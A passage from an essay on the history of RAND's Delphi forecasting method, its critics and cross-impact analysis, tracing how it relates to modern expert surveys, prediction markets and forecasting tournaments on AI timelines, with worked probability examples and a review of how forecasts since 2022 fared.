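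Panels could be biased as well as carelessly chosen. Sackman cited a *New Yorker* report on a Delphi study for the US government about safe levels of asbestos in workplaces. Only one member of its health panel had no financial connection to the asbestos industry. That member asked why anyone needed to guess at the biological effects when studies of deaths among asbestos workers had already measured them.

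Gordon and Helmer had admitted several of these faults ten years earlier. Besides ambiguous wording and changing panels, they acknowledged that less-informed answers had diluted those of the real experts, and that they had not pressed dissenters hard enough for reasons. They described feedback as a mild form of "anonymous social pressure" and called for research to separate that pressure from persuasion. But they assumed throughout that better experts would give better forecasts, so Sackman's challenge to that assumption was new.

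Replies to Sackman appeared in the journal *Technological Forecasting and Social Change* in 1975. Peter Goldschmidt agreed that many Delphi studies were poor, but argued that Sackman had blamed the method for the way people used it. This is a fair answer on wording and the choice of panels, but not on the doubt about expertise, which would affect even a perfectly run study. Joseph Coates argued that Sackman had missed the point, because Delphi was a way to gather considered judgment on problems with no adequate model, not a scientific instrument. If Coates was right, planners have good reason to read the panel's arguments, but less reason to rely on its dates.

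### Cross-impact analysis

Another weakness of the 1964 study was that respondents dated each event in isolation. A machine that could pass difficult tests in English would surely make some other kinds of automation more likely, but the questionnaires gave respondents no place to say so. Gordon and Helmer addressed this with cross-impact analysis, which began as *Future*, a game they designed in 1966 for Kaiser Aluminum. Each card described a possible event and its probability. Players rolled a die to decide whether the event happened, and if it did, they followed the instructions on the back of the card to change the probabilities of other events. The events that had happened by the end made up one possible future. Gordon and others later ran the same procedure many times on a computer.

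The arithmetic is easiest to follow in odds, the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it does not. In an invented example, event A is a machine with an IQ above 150 and event B is widespread use of household robots, both by a given year. An expert gives B a probability of 0.30, so its odds are 0.30/0.70, or about 0.43. The expert also thinks that A would triple these odds, so if A happens they rise to about 1.29, which is a probability of 1.29/2.29, or about 0.56.

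The original 0.30 has to be an average over the futures with A and those without it. If A has a probability of 0.5, then

0.30 = 0.5 × 0.56 + 0.5 × (probability of B without A),

and B without A must have a probability of about 0.04. The expert may be surprised by this. It implies that household robots are almost out of the question unless A happens, and that their odds are over thirty times as high with A as without it. If the expert only meant that the odds with A are three times the odds without A, the right figures are about 0.41 and 0.19. And if A had a probability of 0.6, no answer would work at all, because B without A would need a negative probability. The method can therefore expose contradictions that a list of separate dates would hide.

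Cross-impact analysis cannot show that the estimates are true. A full analysis of the 25 events on the automation chart would take 600 judgments about how one event affects another, mostly based on the same kind of intuition that had produced the dates. In *The Utility of Long-Term Forecasting*, Helmer (1977) called the approach "a better-than-nothing substitute" for the laws that the social sciences lacked. He thought it most useful for comparing plans. In a study of transport in California, for example, planners had to consider technology, land use, energy and people's values together, and no existing theory connected them.

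### Helmer's verdict in 1977

By then Helmer had noticed some disenchantment with long-range forecasting, which he attributed to wrong predictions and to surprises such as the 1973 oil embargo. He thought critics were using the wrong standard, and that a forecaster should remove whatever uncertainty better use of existing knowledge could, and make planners aware of the rest.

The IQ forecast does badly even by this standard. Its third-round quartile range ran to 2025 and so included 2023, but its final range ended in 2000. The study ended up reporting less disagreement about the date than was justified.

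Helmer also maintained that experts' long-range forecasts could be quite accurate. He cited a survey by Robert Ament at the Institute for the Future, and said that when earlier Delphi studies had given events, for example, a 60% chance of occurring by the time of the survey, about 60% of them had occurred. This is the right kind of test, but Ament published in 1970, only six years after the RAND study. His survey could test forecasts for the late 1960s, but not the forecast of a machine expected in 1990.

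In "Problems in Futures Research", an article from the same year, Helmer acknowledged that Delphi still lacked a fully sound theoretical basis. The evidence for it came almost entirely from studies without proper controls or from experiments that used students in place of experts. Helmer had once expected a revolution in the social sciences. He now claimed only that a systematic survey of experts could make forecasts "at least slightly" more precise and reliable, and argued that even a slight improvement in planning might be worth the cost.

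## From Delphi to today's surveys of AI timelines

By the time Helmer made that modest claim, AI researchers had already tried Delphi on their own field. Today's surveys of AI timelines resemble the 1964 study in their use of medians, 50% dates and carefully defined milestones. These similarities are weak evidence that the surveys derive from it, because anyone who wants dates from a group of experts might choose the same techniques. A stated method or a citation is stronger evidence, and by that standard only a few AI studies clearly derive from Helmer's.

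### Two studies from the early 1970s

Firschein, Fischler and two colleagues, from Lockheed and the Stanford Research Institute, named Delphi as their method in *Forecasting and assessing the impact of artificial intelligence on society* (1973). They divided AI into areas, listed products that might come from progress in each, and asked AI experts when each product would exist as a prototype and when it would be on sale. The experts also judged whether the products' uses and consequences were possible and desirable.

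Asking for two dates removed an ambiguity that makes some of the 1964 forecasts hard to score. The medical program MYCIN, for example, would count as a prototype but not a commercial product. Firschein and his colleagues asked about products because they thought machines were still far from anything as complex as human thought.

In a 1972 poll, 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near machine intelligence estimated how many years it would take to build a computing system with the intelligence of an adult human. Michie (1973), of the University of Edinburgh, reported the results in *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence*. He called it an opinion poll and mentioned no second round or feedback. None of his 42 references is to Helmer or to a Delphi study. AI Impacts, the research group that now runs the largest surveys of AI researchers, says in its summary, *Michie Survey*,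 that it is unclear whether Michie ran the poll himself.

In *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?*, Muehlhauser (2016) gives the results as 27% for 20 years or less, 32% for 20 to 50 years and 42% for more than 50 years. The median answer falls in the middle group, but its date depends on how one reads the options. AI Impacts' *Michie and overoptimism* puts it at 50 years, or 2022, but notes that there were apparently only five options and that some people may have rounded up from 35. If the middle group's real expectations were spread evenly between 20 and 50 years, the median would be about 42 years, or 2014. Both dates are far later than RAND's forecast of 1990 for the IQ machine, which was a much easier target.

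The poll also covered a subject missing from the 1964 forecasts, the risk of an eventual "takeover" of human affairs by intelligent machines. About half of those who replied considered the risk negligible. Most of the rest called it substantial, and a few called it overwhelming. Michie described a working party that met in Italy in June 1972 and considered a less dramatic danger, that city dwellers might come to depend on computer networks that nobody could fully understand or control.

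Firschein and colleagues included what appear to be the same poll results in the paper on their Delphi study. After that, Muehlhauser knew of no other expert survey on human-level AI until 2005. AI Impacts studied the 1972 poll closely, so the poll is a documented precedent for the current surveys, but Helmer's influence on them is much harder to establish.

### One questionnaire and thousands of researchers

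Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, asked several groups of experts when a machine would be able to do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. Each expert answered once, rather than over several rounds as in a Delphi study. The median respondent gave a 50% chance of such a machine by 2040–2050 and a 90% chance by 2075.

Katja Grace of AI Impacts has led the largest series, the Expert Survey on Progress in AI. She ran it in 2016 and then every year from 2022 to 2024, as she explains in AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods. The 2023 edition had 2,778 respondents who had published in leading AI conferences and journals. The latest, from December 2024, had 1,580, as AI Impacts reports in *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. In 1964, the final date for the IQ machine came from only 19 people.

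Like Gordon and Helmer, Grace defines a milestone and asks for years and probabilities. But her respondents see no summary of other people's answers, and nobody has to defend an unusual one. Respondents feel no pull towards a median, so the spread of answers gives a truer picture of how much they disagree. However, without feedback between rounds, nobody finds out when two people have read a question differently.

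The headline date is also a different statistic from the one RAND used. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, explains that each respondent gives three pairs of a year and a probability. The analysts fit a continuous curve to these pairs, then combine everyone's curves. Both steps involve judgment. Grace and her colleagues average the curves and find the year when the average probability reaches 50%.

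Taking the median date and averaging the probabilities can give different results from the same answers. Suppose five people have 50% dates of 2030, 2035, 2040, 2100 and 2200. The median date is 2040. Their probabilities for 2040 might be 90%, 70%, 50%, 5% and 0%, which average 43%, so the averaged curve reaches 50% some time after 2040. The averaged curve also combines disagreement between people with each person's own uncertainty, whereas RAND's quartile range showed only the disagreement.

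The forecast date depends far more on the choice of milestone than on the choice of statistic. Grace's surveys define "high-level machine intelligence" as the point when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. In the 2023 survey, the averaged forecast reached a 50% chance of this in 2047, 13 years earlier than in the 2022 survey. Other respondents forecast the "full automation of labor", when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply. Their 50% date was 2116, 48 years earlier than in 2022 but 69 years after the date for high-level machine intelligence.

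This is odd because occupations consist of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation. RAND returned to the subject in Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues' *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review that language models mostly drafted and people directed and checked. The review attributes the discrepancy to the fact that full automation also requires economic deployment, but respondents were told to consider what was feasible and ignore adoption. The order of the questions is a more likely cause. Respondents in the occupations group first dated several particular jobs, including one they expected to be among the last to be automated, and so had difficult cases in mind. In a second round, the researchers could have shown both groups the discrepancy and asked them to explain it.

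Even for the same milestone, forecast dates can depend on the form of the question. Organisers can ask for the probability that something will happen by a given year, or for the year in which its probability reaches 50%. Sarma and colleagues report that framing can shift estimates by ten to fifteen years, and in Grace's surveys people tend to give earlier dates when asked for a year. Gordon and Helmer switched from the first form to the second between rounds, so some of the movement in their dates may have come from that switch, in addition to the changes in wording and panel membership.

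### Delphi and AI forecasting today

Ross Gruetzemacher and colleagues published a true Delphi study of AI in 2021, in the journal that had carried the replies to Sackman. Their panel considered which questions and methods researchers should prioritise when they forecast AI progress, rather than when particular machines would arrive. One of the highest priorities was how to validate forecasts before all the outcomes are known, which is close to the problem Sackman had raised. The panel thought statistical methods were the most promising, but saw value in using others alongside them.

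A newer project comes closer to Helmer's practice of questioning the same people repeatedly. In June 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute began a three-year panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public, who explain their forecasts in writing. In the first three surveys, the experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each and wrote more than 460,000 words of explanation, according to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025). The institute publishes summaries, so participants can learn what others think. But most surveys ask new questions, and months can pass before one is repeated. Answers may therefore change because of news about AI rather than feedback.

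### Markets, tournaments and the exchange of reasons

Helmer expected people to forecast better if they exchanged reasons, but he did not reward accuracy. Prediction markets rely on rewards for accuracy and do not require traders to explain their forecasts. Forecasting tournaments also reward accuracy, and they often let people discuss their reasons in teams.

| Method | Who sees whose reasons | Reward for accuracy | Questions decades away |
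|---|---|---|---|
| RAND's 1964 Delphi | Panel members see an anonymous summary | None | Nobody can score the dates for decades |
| Grace's surveys | Nobody | None | The same |
| Prediction market | Traders see prices, and reasons only if someone volunteers them | Profit or loss | Traders' money is tied up until the contract pays |
| Superforecaster tournament | Often, members of the same team | Scores, sometimes prizes | Scores come too late to select good forecasters |
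| Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament | Team members, then members of other teams | Payments, some of them for predicting other people's forecasts | Other people's opinions stand in for the outcome |

In a prediction market, a contract might pay $1 if an event happens. If its price is 30 cents, anyone who thinks the event has a 50% chance expects to gain 20 cents by buying. Buying pushes the price up, and people with better information have a reason to trade more. Kesten Green, Scott Armstrong and Andreas Graefe compared prediction markets with Delphi in 2007. They thought markets gave people a good incentive to reveal their beliefs, but pointed out that markets need many traders and a clear outcome. Delphi needs neither, and it leaves a record of the reasoning. They concluded that organisations used Delphi far too little.

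Graefe and Armstrong then tested the methods on 227 people, who estimated percentages in answer to ten factual questions. They found no significant overall difference in accuracy between Delphi, prediction markets, ordinary face-to-face meetings and structured meetings. On individual questions, Delphi did better than ordinary meetings twice and never did worse, while markets never did better and did worse three times. Gene Rowe and George Wright had earlier counted the published comparisons between Delphi and a simple statistical average of individual answers. Delphi did better in twelve, worse in two and equally well in two. These results are more favorable to Delphi than those of RAND's own tests, but most of the experiments used short-range questions or questions with known answers. In Graefe and Armstrong's experiment, nobody held private information that a market could have brought out.

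Pavel Atanasov and colleagues (2017) made a larger comparison using real forecasts from a geopolitical tournament with more than 2,400 participants. Market prices were more accurate than a simple average of the forecasts that other participants gave directly. But the direct forecasts of people working in teams were more accurate than market prices once the researchers gave more weight to recent forecasts and to people with good records, and adjusted the averages for excessive caution. Much of this advantage depended on knowing how accurate each person had been before.

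Tournaments can supply that knowledge because they score everybody. A common scoring rule squares the difference between the forecast and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. If someone believes an event has a 30% chance and reports 30%, their expected penalty is 0.3 × 0.7² + 0.7 × 0.3², or 0.21. It rises to 0.25 if they report 10% or 50%. Forecasters therefore minimize their expected penalty by reporting what they believe. Most superforecasters earned the title in a tournament of this kind, and others through a public website, Good Judgment Open. Both dealt mainly with geopolitics over short periods. Superforecasters therefore have the track record that Helmer's experts lacked, but not in forecasting AI decades ahead.

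Long-range questions weaken both kinds of reward. At 4% interest, a dollar in thirty years is worth about 31 cents today, so even a trader who was certain that a contract would pay a dollar then would not want to give more than 31 cents for it. An observer who read that price as a probability would badly underestimate the event's probability. A contract on human extinction has a further problem, because no winner could collect.

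Between June and October 2022, Ezra Karger and colleagues ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which asked 89 superforecasters and 80 experts about threats to humanity up to 2100. Participants forecast alone, then discussed the questions in teams of only superforecasters or only experts, then in mixed teams, and finally read another team's arguments. For outcomes too distant to check, the organisers paid people for predicting what other participants would say. This was meant to encourage people who expect others to reason well to look for the best answer, but the reward still depends on opinions rather than events.

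The discussions changed few minds. At the end, the median superforecaster put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 0.38%, and the median AI expert put it at 3%. In RAND's 1964 study, by contrast, answers converged on most of the repeated questions. One possible explanation is that Helmer's panels were seldom asked about matters on which people had such settled views. Another is that much of RAND's convergence was conformity, as Dalkey's tests suggest, and that people give way less easily when they must argue with each other at length.

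Forecasters can also tie a distant question to something they will observe sooner, much as cross-impact analysis does. METR (2025), which tests the abilities of AI systems, tried this in a pilot with the Forecasting Research Institute. Eight AI forecasting experts and ten superforecasters estimated the chance that AI would soon progress as much in two years as it had in the six from 2018 to 2024. The medians were 20% for the experts and 8% for the superforecasters, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. The estimate rose to 18% on the assumption that AI would outperform human researchers on month-long projects. The exact figures mean little with so few participants, but the method is still useful because planners can use it to identify which event should make them revise their expectations.

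### The record since 2022

In the persuasion tournament, superforecasters gave an average 2.3% chance, and experts 8.6%, that AI would reach the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. It did so in July 2025. Progress on several AI benchmarks was also faster than either group had expected, and the superforecasters were further off. Across all the tournament's short-range questions, however, the two groups were about equally accurate, and people's accuracy had no clear relationship to their views on extinction.

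Later forecasts erred in the same direction. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of predictions with events. Superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most. AI experts came closer but also underestimated it, while the leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Todd, a writer on AI who belongs to the institute's panel, had expected faster progress than most of its members. In August 2025 he predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. AI had reached 94% by September 2026.

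The most striking miss was in Grace's latest survey, where the median estimate in December 2024 for when AI would solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, was about 2054. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved one of those seven in September 2026, some 28 years earlier, and by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems. One forecast that was too late would not show that the researchers were badly calibrated, but so many make a stronger case. The forecasts are not independent, though, because a single mistake about the general pace of AI would make nearly all of them too late.

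Forecasters did better on the economy. Most expected no large effect on output or employment by now, and Todd agrees there has been none. The most aggressive predictions about AI's abilities were too early. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) checked their own scenario, *AI 2027*, in which AI becomes superhuman within a few years. Measured progress in 2025 ran at about 65% of the scenario's pace, a figure they revised to about 75% in July 2026. At 75%, a development they had placed a year away would take 16 months, a much smaller error than most superforecasters made.

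Experts still give fairly distant dates for more general AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports median forecasts of 2050 from experts and 2047 from superforecasters, based on a survey from April and May 2026. The milestone was a commercial AI system that outperforms 90th-percentile professionals on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. Central estimates from prediction markets and models based on computing power fall in the 2030s, according to Sarma and colleagues, though often for easier milestones.

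The institute's date of 2050 assumes that the milestone will arrive before 2100, which the median expert gave an 80% chance. Together, the two figures imply only a 40% chance by 2050 (0.8 × 0.5), so the overall 50% date is later. The experts' conditional probability rises from 50% in 2050 to 75% in 2065. An overall chance of 50% requires a conditional probability of 62.5%, halfway between these, which puts the date at about 2057. This is approximate, since medians of separate answers do not combine exactly.

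The experts were also predicting when most members of the panel would agree that such a system existed, and agreement could lag behind the event. In an earlier question of this type, participants had predicted what share of the panel would eventually choose each of several descriptions of AI progress, and the Forecasting Research Institute had presented their answers as the probabilities of those descriptions. The two can differ, since someone who expects 25% of a panel to choose "rapid progress" may be quite sure that progress will not be rapid. The institute corrected its report after readers objected, according to the discussion under its *Introducing LEAP*.

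The panel improves on the 1964 study in one respect, because the institute can follow the same people over time. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023-2026* (2026) points out that a group's forecast can change just because different people are answering. The institute compared the ratings that 264 experts and superforecasters gave AI's likely impact by 2040, first in mid-2025 and again in spring 2026. On a scale where 8 means comparable to electricity, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The change was real but modest, and about three-quarters of the participants moved by no more than one point.

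The same survey included a forecast of the longest software tasks that AI could complete with 80% reliability by the end of 2026, measured by the time a human expert would need. The medians were 3.4 hours for experts and 3.5 for superforecasters, up from 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. On 8 May, three days before it closed, METR reported a model that could already manage 3 hours and 6 minutes.
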